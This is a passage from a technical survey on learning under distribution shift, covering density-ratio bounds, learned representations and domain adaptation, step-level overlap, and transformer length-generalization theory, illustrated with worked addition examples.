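If f can be any function, it can equal 1 on uncovered problems and 0 on all others. The numerator is then m² and the variance under S is zero, so the divergence is infinite whenever m > 0. In *Tailored Overlap for Learning Under Distribution Shift*, Bruns-Smith, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) propose restricting f to a class suited to the task, which can make the divergence finite even when the supports are disjoint. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) similarly refines bounds based on density ratios. Its bounds allow the ratio to be infinite with positive probability, and we can tighten them by comparing the two distributions only on events that functions in the class can distinguish.

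For example, suppose the right answer is y = βx plus random noise, with training inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and test inputs uniform between 2 and 3. The ordinary chi-squared divergence is infinite, but restricted to linear functions it is 48. If the estimate of β is off by e, the resulting squared prediction error at x is e²x², which averages e²/3 over the training inputs and 19e²/3 over the test inputs. The error from estimating β is therefore only 19 times as large on the test, even though no test input falls within the training range.

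### Correctly specified models

The line extrapolates well because the same number β determines the answers in training and in the test. This is the simplest case of a correctly specified parametric model, in which the true answers, or their probabilities, follow a known formula with a fixed number of unknown parameters. Shimodaira showed that equal weights are best for such models in large samples. *Lecture 3* (Feng and Tian, 2024), a set of slides on covariate shift, explains why. The true parameters give the highest expected log-likelihood at every input, so they are optimal under any distribution of inputs. The same parameters are therefore optimal for easy and hard problems. The training data must also have enough "curvature", meaning that wrong parameters fit them noticeably worse.

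Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, turn this into a guarantee for finite samples. They use the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood falls as the parameters move away from the truth. Let I_S and I_T be the Fisher information under the training and test distributions. Once the training set is large enough, the model's expected test loss exceeds that of the true parameters by at most a constant and a logarithmic factor times

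Tr(I_T·I_S⁻¹)/n

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix. The inverse of I_S reflects how uncertain the parameters remain after training, and I_T reflects how much that uncertainty matters on the test. The density ratio can be unbounded, and the learner needs neither weights nor test problems. Ge and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

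The trace for the line through the origin is 19, compared with 1 if the test inputs came from the training distribution. The increase is larger for more flexible formulas. The trace rises from 2 to 50 for a line with an intercept, and from 3 to 3,171, more than 1,000-fold, for a quadratic curve.

One of Ge and colleagues' examples is a linear regression with independent, normally distributed features whose means differ between training and test. With 10 features of equal spread in both sets and a shift of 10 standard deviations, the trace rises from 10 to 110. The second moment of the importance weights would be e¹⁰⁰, so weighting would not work in practice. However, the guarantee applies only above a minimum sample size. For a logistic regression with 10 features and a comparable shift, that minimum is about 10 billion examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ge and colleagues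 say this figure may be far from tight.

For addition, whether the theorem applies depends on the choice of formula. Suppose a model outputs a·x + b·y, where x and y are the two numbers. Two short sums are usually enough to determine that a = b = 1, and the model is then right at every length. Now suppose the model has a separate coefficient for each digit position. This formula is also correctly specified, with coefficients of 1, 10, 100 and so on. But the sixth to tenth digits are always zero in training, so training doesn't constrain their coefficients, I_S has no inverse, and the theorem doesn't apply. A fitting method that prefers small coefficients would set the unconstrained ones to zero, and the model would then add only the last five digits.

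Ge and colleagues argue that correct specification is increasingly realistic, because large modern models are expressive enough to approximate almost any true distribution. But a more expressive model also has more parameters that easy problems may leave undetermined, as the digit coefficients show. If the model is misspecified, equal weights are no longer the best choice. Ge and colleagues also give a guarantee for weighted training, but it requires a bounded density ratio, so it doesn't cover missing support.

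### Polynomials and features that never vary

Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, prove a bound for polynomials that holds even when the supports are disjoint. Suppose the model f and the true function f* are polynomials of degree at most k. Choose a distribution μ that covers both S and T and is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for a bell curve or a uniform distribution on an interval. Let r_S and r_T be the largest values of S/μ and T/μ. Then

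E_T[(f − f*)²] ≤ C_k · r_T · r_S^(2k) · E_S[(f − f*)²]

where C_k depends only on the degree. For training inputs between 0 and 1 and test inputs between 2 and 3, we can take μ to be uniform between 0 and 3, so both ratios are 3. The bound is then 27·C₁ times the training error for lines, and each further degree multiplies it by 9, apart from the change in C_k. The proof uses the fact that a low-degree polynomial cannot be close to zero over a large region unless it is small overall.

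The result does not carry over directly to yes-or-no features. If each feature is coded as −1 or +1 and the first one, x₁, is always −1 in training, then the functions x₁ + 1 and 0 agree on every training problem but differ by 2 on every test problem where x₁ = +1. Kalavasis and colleagues show that transfer is still possible if no single feature has much influence on the error f − f*. But a learner cannot check this for a feature that never varies in training, such as whether a problem contains nested brackets.

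Neural networks can also behave quite differently from polynomials. Kalavasis and colleagues fitted a degree-20 polynomial and a six-layer network to the function sin(2πx)·sin(2πy), using points with x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1. They then compared the two over a square from −5 to 5 in both directions. Although the function is not a low-degree polynomial, the fitted polynomial approximated it on a significant part of the unseen region. The network failed completely outside the training region. They conclude that a theorem like theirs cannot hold for neural networks in general.

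### Failures that easy data do not reveal

Now suppose the right answer equals x up to x = 1 but stays at 1 for every larger x. The line y = x fits training data with inputs between 0 and 1 perfectly. On test inputs between 2 and 3, its mean squared error is 7/3, and more training data does not reduce it. The 19-fold increase applied only to the error from estimating the slope, and only if the line continues past x = 1.

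A curve between 0 and 1 would have shown up in the easy data, but a bend that starts at 1 does not. A straight line and one that bends at 1 both fit those data, just as both labelling rules for sums fit theirs. Johansson and colleagues call the right answers in such cases "not identifiable". Assuming a straight line makes them identifiable because it leaves only one rule, but that rule may be wrong.

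Bruns-Smith and Feller offer some protection against assuming the wrong class of functions. The bias stays small for some functions outside the class if extreme inputs are rare enough and the weighted training distribution is close to the test distribution in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. No weights can bring it below m, so the result offers little protection when half the test is uncovered.

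Assuming too small a Lipschitz constant can make intervals look more precise while making them less likely to contain the true value, as simulations in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) show. The paper bounds the effects of changing people's exposure to a treatment when some levels of exposure do not occur for some people. Its intervals were meant to contain the true value at least 95% of the time. On average, they did so 99.0% of the time with a reference constant calculated from the true functions, 97.3% with half that constant, and 92.6% with a quarter of it. Their average width fell from 1.82 to 1.32 over the same range.

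### Sensitivity analysis

Because easy data cannot determine K, one can report the bound for a range of K values, which is called a sensitivity analysis. In the addition example, the upper end is 2% + 1.5K, with K in percentage points per digit, until the limit at length 10 reaches 100%. Beyond that point, the upper end rises more slowly as K increases.

| Largest change per digit, K | Highest error at length 10 | Upper end for the whole test |
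|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2% | 2% |
| 2 points | 12% | 5% |
| 4 points | 22% | 8% |
| 10 points | 52% | 17% |
| 20 points | 100% | 32% |
| 50 points | 100% | 46% |
| 98 points | 100% | 51% |

The table shows that guaranteeing a test error of at most 5% requires a K of no more than 2 points per digit. Khan and colleagues recommend working in this order, first deciding what a policy must achieve and then judging whether the smoothness this requires is plausible. In the Yahoo experiment, for example, they could guarantee a click rate of at least 4.5% for one of the new policies if K was at most 0.5.

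Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, use the same idea to check estimates of a treatment's effect. They use standard confidence intervals where treated and untreated people overlap well, and the worst case over all Lipschitz functions where they don't. They raise the Lipschitz constant until the finding no longer holds, and compare that value with how quickly outcomes vary in the region of good overlap. They criticise Khan and colleagues' method for depending on how accurately the fitted model describes the covered cases, which can weaken its guarantee in small samples. Their own intervals are valid in finite samples if the noise is normally distributed with a known variance.

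The comparison with the region of good overlap can mislead when the uncovered problems are all harder. In the addition example, the error rate does not change between lengths 1 and 5, so an allowance of 2 points per digit looks generous. It looks just as generous for the model that ignores every digit beyond the last five. Justifying that allowance requires some other reason to expect gradual change past length 5, such as knowledge of how the model computes its answers.

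## Overlap in learned representations

We may know which features of a problem a model uses to compute its answer. A model that uses only the last digit of each number treats 123,456 + 222,222 as it treats 6 + 2, so six-digit sums give it no new inputs if it has trained on all pairs of single digits. In general, a representation φ maps each problem x to features z = φ(x), and the model predicts from z alone. Overlap can then hold for the features even when it fails for the problems.

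### How merging problems creates overlap

If we apply φ to problems drawn from S, their features have the distribution

S_φ(z) = Σ_{x: φ(x)=z} S(x)

and T_φ is the corresponding distribution for T. Overlap holds in representation space if S_φ(z) is positive wherever T_φ(z) is. The uncovered mass there, m_φ, is the probability that a test problem has features that no training problem can have.

A representation φ can add overlap but cannot remove it. If a test problem lies in the support of S, its features are also covered, so m_φ ≤ m. An invertible φ gives each problem its own features, so m_φ = m. A constant φ gives all problems the same features, so m_φ = 0 for any two distributions.

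Merging problems that share a feature value also makes the weights more stable. If S covers T, the density ratio of a feature value z is the average of w over the training problems with that value, so merging cannot increase the largest weight or the second moment of the weights. This is why Mandoline got more stable weights from a few chosen properties than from a full set of features.

### Merged problems may need different answers

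Covariate shift can fail after merging. The probability of answer y given features z is an average over the merged problems:

T(y|z) = Σ_{x: φ(x)=z} T(x)·p(y|x) / T_φ(z)

The same formula with S in place of T gives S(y|z). If the merged problems have different answers and occur in different proportions in S and T, then S(y|z) and T(y|z) can differ even though p(y|x) is the same in both. Johansson and colleagues point out that only an invertible φ prevents this in general. For a particular task, φ also prevents it if the problems it merges always have the same answer.

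In the addition example, the last digits of the two numbers meet this condition if the question is whether the sum is even. If one-digit numbers include 0, last digits are equally likely at every length. The features then have the same distribution in training and test, so m_φ = 0 and every weight is 1.

The task could instead be to decide whether the sum has more digits than the larger addend, as with 6 + 7 = 13 but not 6 + 2 = 8. The features and the overlap are the same as before, but for longer numbers the answer depends mostly on the first digits, which the features no longer include. The best rule the model can learn from training is to answer yes only if the last digits add up to at least 10. That rule is wrong on 39.7% of training sums and 45.4% of test sums.

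The test error is higher because the features predict different answers in the two sets. When the last digits add up to less than 10, the right answer is yes for 47% of training sums but 54% of test sums, so the better guess is "no" in training and "yes" in the test. The arithmetic is the same in both sets, but one-digit sums, whose answer in this case is always no, are twice as common in training.

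Here we can at least tell from the 39.7% training error that the features are poor. But a representation can also fit the training data perfectly and still fail on every test problem.

### Two perfect fits with opposite results

Johansson and colleagues give an example with points in the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. Training points are uniform over the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and test points are uniform over the other two. The label is 1 if the second coordinate is positive and 0 otherwise. The training and test supports don't overlap, so m = 1.

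Suppose one representation keeps only the first coordinate and another keeps only the second. Each coordinate on its own is uniform from −1 to 1 in both the training and test data, so the two distributions match perfectly under either representation. In training, the coordinates have opposite signs, so the rules "1 if the first coordinate is negative" and "1 if the second coordinate is positive" both fit the data perfectly. In the test, the coordinates have the same sign, and the first rule is wrong on every point while the second is still right on every point.

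(The paper prints the same rule, "1 if positive", for both representations, but for the first coordinate the rule has to be reversed to fit the training data. It also assigns both test errors to the second representation. The error of 1 belongs to the first, and only for rules that fit the training data.)

Here, a representation exists that matches the domains and predicts every label correctly. Johansson and colleagues show with this example that its existence is not enough, because a learner cannot identify it from the labelled training points and unlabelled test points.

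### The term that nobody can observe

Their second theorem extends the bound from the support sufficiency divergence to models that predict from features:

R_T ≤ E_S[w_ε(z)·L(z)] + M·d_ε(S_φ‖T_φ) + η

The first two terms are as before, but with features in place of problems. The third is the excess information loss:

η = Σ_z T_φ(z)·[L_T(z) − L_S(z)]

L_S(z) is the model's average loss on training problems with features z, and L_T(z) is its average loss on test problems with the same features. For the question about extra digits, the weights are all 1 and the divergence is zero, so η is the whole 5.7-point gap between 39.7% and 45.4%. In the square, η is 1 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second.

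We can estimate the first two terms from labelled training problems and unlabelled test problems, but not η, because L_T(z) depends on the answers to test problems. An invertible φ makes η zero but leaves the uncovered mass at m. A φ that merges uncovered problems with covered ones reduces the uncovered mass but may increase η by as much. The worst-case interval from 1% to 51% holds for any model with 2% error on short sums, whatever features it uses.

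Johansson and colleagues conjecture that, for smooth enough problems, η increases as φ gets further from being invertible. This would justify the common practice of training features that can be used to reconstruct the input. But the closer φ is to being invertible, the less overlap it can add.

### Training features to match

Many methods for domain adaptation train φ to make the two feature distributions alike. In the best known, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), an encoder computes features, a label classifier predicts answers from them, and a domain classifier uses them to predict whether a problem came from training or from the test. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the label classifier's error on training problems and raise the domain classifier's error on all problems.

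The usual justification for this training is that it reduces the first two terms of the bound R_S + d/2 + λ. However, λ, the error of the best joint classifier, now depends on φ. Predicting from features cannot increase d, but it cannot reduce λ either.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that λ can rise from 0 to 1. In their example, training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Test inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 is right on both sets, so λ = 0. Suppose φ adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every test input. Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, but label 1 belongs to the upper half in training and the lower half in the test. Any classifier on these features is right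 about a given value in exactly one of the two sets, so its two error rates add up to 1, and λ = 1. A classifier with no training error therefore gets every test input wrong.

Matching causes a further problem when the proportions of answers differ between the two sets. Suppose a model judges whether proposed solutions are correct, and 80% of the solutions to easy problems are correct but only 40% of those to hard ones. If the features match exactly, the model must answer "correct" equally often in both sets. If it has no training error, it does so 80% of the time, so at least 40% of its answers on hard problems are wrong. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, prove more generally that if a yes-or-no classifier has no training error and the features match, its test error is at least the difference between the two proportions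 of positive labels.

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect matching:

R_S + R_T ≥ ½·(d_JS(answers) − d_JS(features))²

The bound holds when the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are disjoint. For the judged solutions with matched features, the bound is 6%, much weaker than the 40% from counting answers. Matching features can be unsafe even when the proportions of answers are equal. In the example of shifted inputs, half the labels in each set are 1, so both bounds are zero, but the errors add up to 1.

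The problem also appears in practice. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four transfers among three collections of digit images, in which the digits occur in different proportions. Test accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy kept rising. Johansson and colleagues removed more and more digits from the test set while keeping all ten in training, and DANN's test accuracy got steadily worse, even where the training images covered the test images. When they refitted only the final classifier with test labels, it did almost as well as a model trained entirely on test labels. The learned features still contained the information needed to recognise the digits, but the same features could stand for different digits in training and test.

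### Covering instead of matching

Overlap requires only that training features cover test features. Wu and colleagues therefore replace exact matching with the condition T_φ(z)/S_φ(z) ≤ 1 + β for every z, which allows the proportions of answers to differ between training and test data. If positive labels rise from 50% in training to 90% in testing, β must be at least 0.9/0.5 − 1 = 0.8 for a perfect classifier to remain possible.

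They tested the method on synthetic data with exactly this change in proportions, in which training and test points of each class overlapped slightly. A classifier trained without adaptation was right on 89% of test points, DANN on 59%, and the best relaxed variants on 99.9%. They also tested it on MNIST and USPS, two collections of handwritten digits. The training data always included all ten digits, but the test data sometimes included only five.

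| Training and test sets | Test digits | No adaptation | DANN | Best relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 67.5% |
| MNIST to USPS | 0–9 | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 86.6% |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 45.4% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4% | 81.9% | 78.8% |

The last column overstates performance, because it shows the best of six variants, and picking the best one requires test labels. In the second row, the six variants ranged from 48.7% to 67.5%, and two did worse than no adaptation.

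Covering the test features does not ensure that φ merges the right problems. The shifted inputs above satisfy the condition with β = 0 and still produce 100% error. Wu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that chains of similar problems connect the test to the training data. Suppose φ is Lipschitz with constant L and keeps the two classes of training problems at least Δ apart in feature space. From nearly every test problem, one must be able to reach a problem in the region that training covers by steps shorter than Δ/L, through test problems that all have the same answer. Each step is then too short to cross the gap between the classes. Their example is a classifier of cats and dogs that trains on small and medium animals and is tested on medium and large ones. The bound is

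R_T ≤ (1 + β)·R_S + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)·δ₂ + δ₃

where δ₁ is the test probability in places where the feature ratio exceeds 1 + β, δ₂ is the training probability outside the well-separated classes, and δ₃ is the test probability that no such chain connects. With a training error of 2%, β = 1 and 1% for each δ, the test error is at most 12%. One can check δ₁ and δ₂ with the available data, but δ₃ depends on the answers to hard problems. The assumption also requires each chain to end where training and test problems overlap, so it does not cover disjoint supports.

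In a later paper, *CASUAL*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2023) align supports separately for each class. They argue that aligning only the overall supports can still place test problems of one class among training problems of another. Since test labels are missing, they use the model's own predictions instead and take steps to limit the build-up of errors. The method can't correct a model that is consistently wrong, because if the model labels all the shifted test inputs incorrectly, its predicted classes still line up perfectly with the training classes.

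### The ideal representation

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, work out exactly which representations make training on one domain sufficient. They consider a family of domains, any of which can be the training or the test distribution. The learner knows the training distribution completely, so there is no sampling error, and may choose any predictor that minimises the training risk. They score a representation by its test risk averaged over pairs of domains, assuming the learner chooses the worst of these predictors for each pair.

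The theorem has two assumptions. The best prediction for a given problem must be the same in every domain that contains it, and every domain must contain the same set of best predictions. For yes-or-no questions, the second assumption requires both answers to occur in every domain. A representation then has the best possible score if and only if

1. its features allow predictions as good as any representation allows, averaged over the domains, and
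2. its features have the same support in every domain.

With such a representation, a learner trained on one domain does as well on another as it would if trained on that domain's labels. The supports have to be equal because any domain may be used for training. If training always uses easy problems and testing uses hard ones, it is enough that the support of the easy features contains the support of the hard features.

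One ideal representation is the correct answer itself. If the task is to decide whether a sum is even, a feature that labels the sum "even" or "odd" predicts the answer perfectly and has the same support at every length. But computing that feature for a hard problem amounts to solving the problem. Ruan and colleagues prove a negative result for representations chosen using only the training domain. Under minor conditions, for every test domain outside the training support where such a representation beats a constant one, there are many where it does worse.

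One experiment tested the role of information about the test style using PACS, a collection of pictures in four styles, such as photographs and sketches. An encoder first learned a representation from labelled pictures. A classifier was then trained on the training style together with wrongly labelled pictures from the test style, to approximate the worst predictor that fits the training style. The average log-likelihood of the right label, where 0 is perfect, was −0.8 when the encoder had learned from all four styles and −4.2 when it had not seen the test style.

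Ruan and colleagues prove that a learner can also find an ideal representation from paired descriptions instead of labels, if inputs with the same descriptions have the same best prediction and the same descriptions occur in every domain. Captions nearly meet these conditions, because a photograph and a sketch of a dog may both have the caption "a dog". CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and such text. After further training with a penalty for features that reveal the domain, a large version of CLIP reached 94.9% on an unseen PACS style, compared with 87.2% for the best earlier method. On pictures from wildlife cameras it reached only 40.6%, compared with 54.4% for the best earlier method. Ruan and colleagues think this is because CLIP's training data lacked such images.

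### Representations with experimental constraints

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Fusion*, use a small amount of data from the uncovered region. A ride-hailing company has abundant records of its ordinary decisions, but its rules exclude some actions in some situations. A smaller randomised experiment includes those combinations. Du and colleagues distinguish two cases:

- In marginal non-overlap, the ordinary records never contain a certain action in any situation. A representation of situations cannot help, because the action is missing whichever situations it merges.
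- In conditional non-overlap, every action occurs somewhere, but some are missing in certain situations. A representation can then merge those situations with others in which the action does occur.

Suppose the training data includes subtraction only up to five digits and no multiplication. A representation that ignores length can create overlap between the training data and longer subtractions, but ignoring length doesn't create overlap with multiplication problems.

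Du and colleagues train the representation and the predictor together. They minimise the prediction error on ordinary records, penalise differences between the feature distributions of the two sources, and impose one condition for each action k other than a reference action:

E[(D_k − p_k)·(Y − prediction)] = 0

The expectation is over the experiment, D_k is 1 if the company took action k and 0 otherwise, p_k is the known probability of that action, and Y is the outcome. The condition requires the prediction errors to be uncorrelated with the random choice of action. It concerns an average, so errors in different situations can cancel out.

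Their trade-off theorem gives an upper bound on the violation of these conditions after applying φ. The bound is the sum of the original violation, a term for the remaining mismatch, and a term for the information lost. It is never below the original violation, so the theorem does not show that a representation helps. A separate result does show an improvement, but it assumes that a small enough mismatch makes the violation small.

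In four ride-hailing datasets of 10 million records each, the method beat the company's production model and models trained on either source alone. On two of the datasets, it matched a model trained on an equally large sample of purely randomised data. In simulations with severe non-overlap, an older method that only aligned distributions brought them closer together but predicted much less accurately. These results depend on observed outcomes from the uncovered region, so the equivalent for easy and hard problems would be a training set that includes some labelled hard problems.

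### Do pretrained models place hard problems among easy ones?

A large pretrained language model computes thousands of features for each problem, and studies of difficulty suggest that hard problems often don't lie among the easy ones in that feature space. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) used linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's internal features, to predict problems' difficulty scores in 60 model variants. The paper treats strong performance as evidence of a linear "easy-hard" axis. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe on the features of the last token sorted problems from DeepMath, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, into clear difficulty levels.

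If a probe predicted difficulty without error, a cut-off on its output would separate all easy problems from all hard ones, and m_φ would be 1. An imperfect probe leaves room for overlap, but the overlap may be small. If a classifier tells equal numbers of easy and hard problems apart with 90% accuracy, the total variation distance between their feature distributions is at least 0.8, where 1 means disjoint. Removing the difficulty axis from the features gives another representation that merges problems, and it may discard information the answers depend on.

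Two tests on unlabelled problems could support the hope that easy and hard problems overlap in the learned representation. One trains flexible classifiers to distinguish easy from hard problems by their features and checks whether accuracy on new problems stays near 50%. The failure of a single weak classifier is little evidence of overlap. The other test measures the distance from each hard problem to its nearest training problem and compares it with the same distance for easy problems left out of training. If the distances are similar, the hard problems lie among the easy ones at about the resolution of the training sample.

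Neither measurement shows that neighbouring problems have the same answer. In the square and the shifted-input example, hard and easy features match perfectly, yet every prediction can be wrong. Two word problems that differ only in using "more" or "fewer" may also have similar features but different answers. Testing for this requires labelled hard problems. One can then fit a predictor to the features of easy problems and measure its error on the hard ones. If the error is high, refitting the predictor on some of the hard labels, as Johansson and colleagues did for digits, helps show whether the features lack the necessary information or mean something different on hard problems.

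The pretraining text may have included hard problems with their solutions, in which case the features come partly from labelled hard data. Even a low error would therefore not show that easy labels alone were enough. The wildlife pictures suggest how much the coverage of pretraining data can matter.

When answers are open-ended, a test problem may not share its answer with any training problem. If training contains only short sums, the total of two ten-digit numbers is larger than every total in training. No easy neighbour then has the right answer, so the second assumption of Ruan and colleagues fails. But each digit of the total has only ten possible values and depends on two digits and a carry, all of which can occur in short sums.

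## Long problems built from steps seen in training

Adding two ten-digit numbers by hand takes the same kind of steps as adding two five-digit numbers. In each column, you add two digits and a carry, write down one digit, and carry 0 or 1 to the next column. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, and all of them can occur in the middle columns of a five-digit problem. If the training set has only five-digit problems and the test set only ten-digit ones, the two distributions over whole problems have disjoint supports, but every column addition in the test can also occur in training.

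### What step-level overlap requires

The context of a step is the information that determines its right answer, such as the two digits and the carry in a column addition. Step-level overlap supports a guarantee for long problems if three conditions hold:

1. The right answer to each step depends only on a context of bounded size, however long the problem is.
2. Every context that can arise in a test problem can also arise in a training problem.
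3. The model's answer to a step depends only on the context, not on the step's position or the length of the problem.

In the original addition example, the density ratio has no finite bound for whole sums, but for column additions it is at most about 1.7. (The highest ratio belongs to columns that contain a 0 and receive a carry. These are more common in long sums, because the last column never receives a carry and the leading digit of a long number is never 0.)

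Suppose the model gets 0.2% of the training columns wrong when it has the right carry. Its error rate on test columns is then at most 1.7 × 0.2% = 0.34%. Test sums have 5.5 columns on average, so at most 5.5 × 0.34%, or about 1.9%, of the sums contain an error. This bound leaves out the final step of writing a leading 1 if a carry remains. Without the three conditions, the bound for the same test was above 50%.

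The model that adds only the last five digits of each number breaks the third condition. It adds every column in the training problems correctly but ignores the sixth column, even though the digits there also appeared in training.

A model can also fail to find the context. In a five-digit sum written on one line without spaces, the two digits of a column are 6 characters apart. In a ten-digit sum they are 11 characters apart, a distance that never occurs in training. A model that has learned to look a fixed number of characters back will add the wrong digits, even if it has learned all 200 combinations.

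### How step errors add up

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and the answer is right only if all n steps are right. The error rate is then 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The table uses ε = 0.2%. Its last column shows the highest possible error rate without assuming independence, which is n·ε, capped at 100%.

| Steps | Error rate if step errors are independent | Highest possible error rate |
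|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 500 | 63% | 100% |

The total error rate can also stay low when errors are dependent. If a model misreads the layout of 0.2% of problems, gets every column of those wrong, and makes no mistakes on the rest, its error rate is 0.2% at every length.

Tests on short problems can miss a step error rate that matters for long ones. A model that gets 1,000 five-digit sums right could have a true error rate of up to 0.3% per sum, with 95% confidence. If errors are independent, that is 0.06% per column, or 3% over 50 columns. To keep the error rate on 50-step problems below 1%, the step error rate must be below about 0.02%.

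### Contexts that arise only in long problems

Long multiplication can break the second condition. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers column by column, adding the digit products that belong to each column and the carry from the previous one. The carry can be as high as 44 for two five-digit numbers and 89 for two ten-digit numbers. Carries from 45 to 89 never occur in training on five-digit numbers, so the model has no training examples of how to continue from them.

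A different layout removes the gap. If the model multiplies by one digit at a time and adds each result to a running total, no carry exceeds 8 at any length. Step-level overlap therefore depends on both the task and how the model sets out its working.

The size of the steps can matter even when all the contexts occur in training. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, 2025) tested this with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The models had to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. They wrote down the running answer after every bit, or only after every second, third or fourth bit. A context is the last answer and the bits in the next step, so there are 4 possible contexts with the smallest steps and 32 with the largest.

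All four versions were almost perfect at the training lengths. On longer strings, the versions with smaller, simpler steps did better, even though having more steps gave them more chances to make a mistake.

### A finite training length

Length generalization is the ability of a model trained on short inputs to handle longer ones. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that some finite training length is enough for this on a certain class of tasks. A task is in the class if a single idealised transformer can solve it at every length while using position only to compare nearby positions or pick out repeating patterns, such as every third position.

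The learner chooses among transformers that accept inputs up to length n, picking one that is exactly right on all inputs up to length n/2 and comes close to minimising a penalty on complexity. The theorem states that once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is also right on all inputs up to length n. The penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain. The theorem doesn't give this length, so a wrong algorithm may still fit a particular training set.

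The class excludes adding n-digit numbers and copying arbitrary strings. For tasks in the class, the information from the first half of an input that is needed to process the second half fits into a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. When the first half is one of two numbers to be added, all n of its digits are needed. Each column addition has a small context, but a transformer of this kind cannot keep finding the matching digits as the numbers grow.

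Models do not always fail outside the class. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit sums. Training on 30-digit sums did carry over to 60 digits, and beyond a certain amount, more data made little difference.

Huang, Yang and colleagues tested their theory on transformers trained on inputs up to length 50 and evaluated on lengths 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. They showed that 13 of the languages are in the class and four are not. The models generalised on the 13 and failed on the other four. The researchers chose the training settings partly by accuracy on lengths 51 to 100, so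 the models had some indirect help from longer inputs.

### How long is long enough?

A finite training length may be far too large to be useful. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues study C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier symbols and compare the counts, and which closely matches what transformers can compute. They prove that no computable function of a program's size bounds the training length needed to identify it, even when the counts are nested only two deep. For transformers with fixed precision, which round every number to a fixed set of values, a training length exponential in the program's size is enough, and in the worst case necessary.

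These results assume a learner that can search through all programs up to a given size. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) analyses a learner that picks the simplest program consistent with the training data, and shows that this learner succeeds whenever some learner can guarantee success from a computable training length. But finding the simplest program is computationally intractable in general.

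Transformers can also fail in practice on a task in the favourable class. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the task of deciding whether a marked symbol appears an even number of times in a string that contains it at most k times. The task is in the class for every k, yet transformers fail to generalise to longer strings at k = 50. The paper's upper bound on the number of training strings needed grows exponentially with k. For the easier task of checking whether the symbol appears more than k times, the bound grows only polynomially, and transformers generalised much better on such tasks. The exponential upper bound is consistent with the failure but does not prove that so many strings are necessary.

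### Simulating long inputs with short ones

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, give explicit training lengths for small transformers in the class studied by Huang, Yang and colleagues. They show that for every long input there is a short one on which the learned model and the true rule each give nearly the same output as on the long one. If the model and the rule agree on the short input, they must nearly agree on the long one.

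Suppose the right output depends only on the proportion of 1s in a string. A string of 1,000 symbols with 300 ones then has the same answer as a string of 10 symbols with three. If the learned model's output also depends only on the proportion, it gives the same output for both strings. A model that is right on the short training string is therefore also right on the long one, given the assumption that the correct function and the learned model both belong to this class of functions.

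For one layer with finite precision, agreement to within ε on all inputs up to length N implies agreement to within a constant times ε at every length, if N is of the order of

max{2^(p/γ), L²·Δ⁷·|Σ|⁶·τ²/ε²}

Here p is the number of bits of precision, and γ is the smallest gap between the attention scores that decide which earlier symbols count. L measures the size of the model's weights, Δ is the period of its position patterns, |Σ| is the number of different symbols, and τ is how far back the model can compare positions. With p = 16 and γ = 1, the first term is 65,536, and halving γ raises it to 4.3 billion. Izzo and colleagues note that the behaviour this term guarantees can appear at much shorter lengths. They also prove a bound for two-layer models with infinite precision, in which the required length can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

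Another of their theorems replaces agreement on every input with a small average error, which is closer to what one can measure. It requires long and short inputs to be statistically similar. They point out that no bound on the training length can exist if long inputs use symbols that never appear in short ones. Roughly the same problem arises if those symbols are very rare in short inputs. Both cases violate the second condition for step-level overlap, the first because contexts are missing and the second because the overlap is too small.

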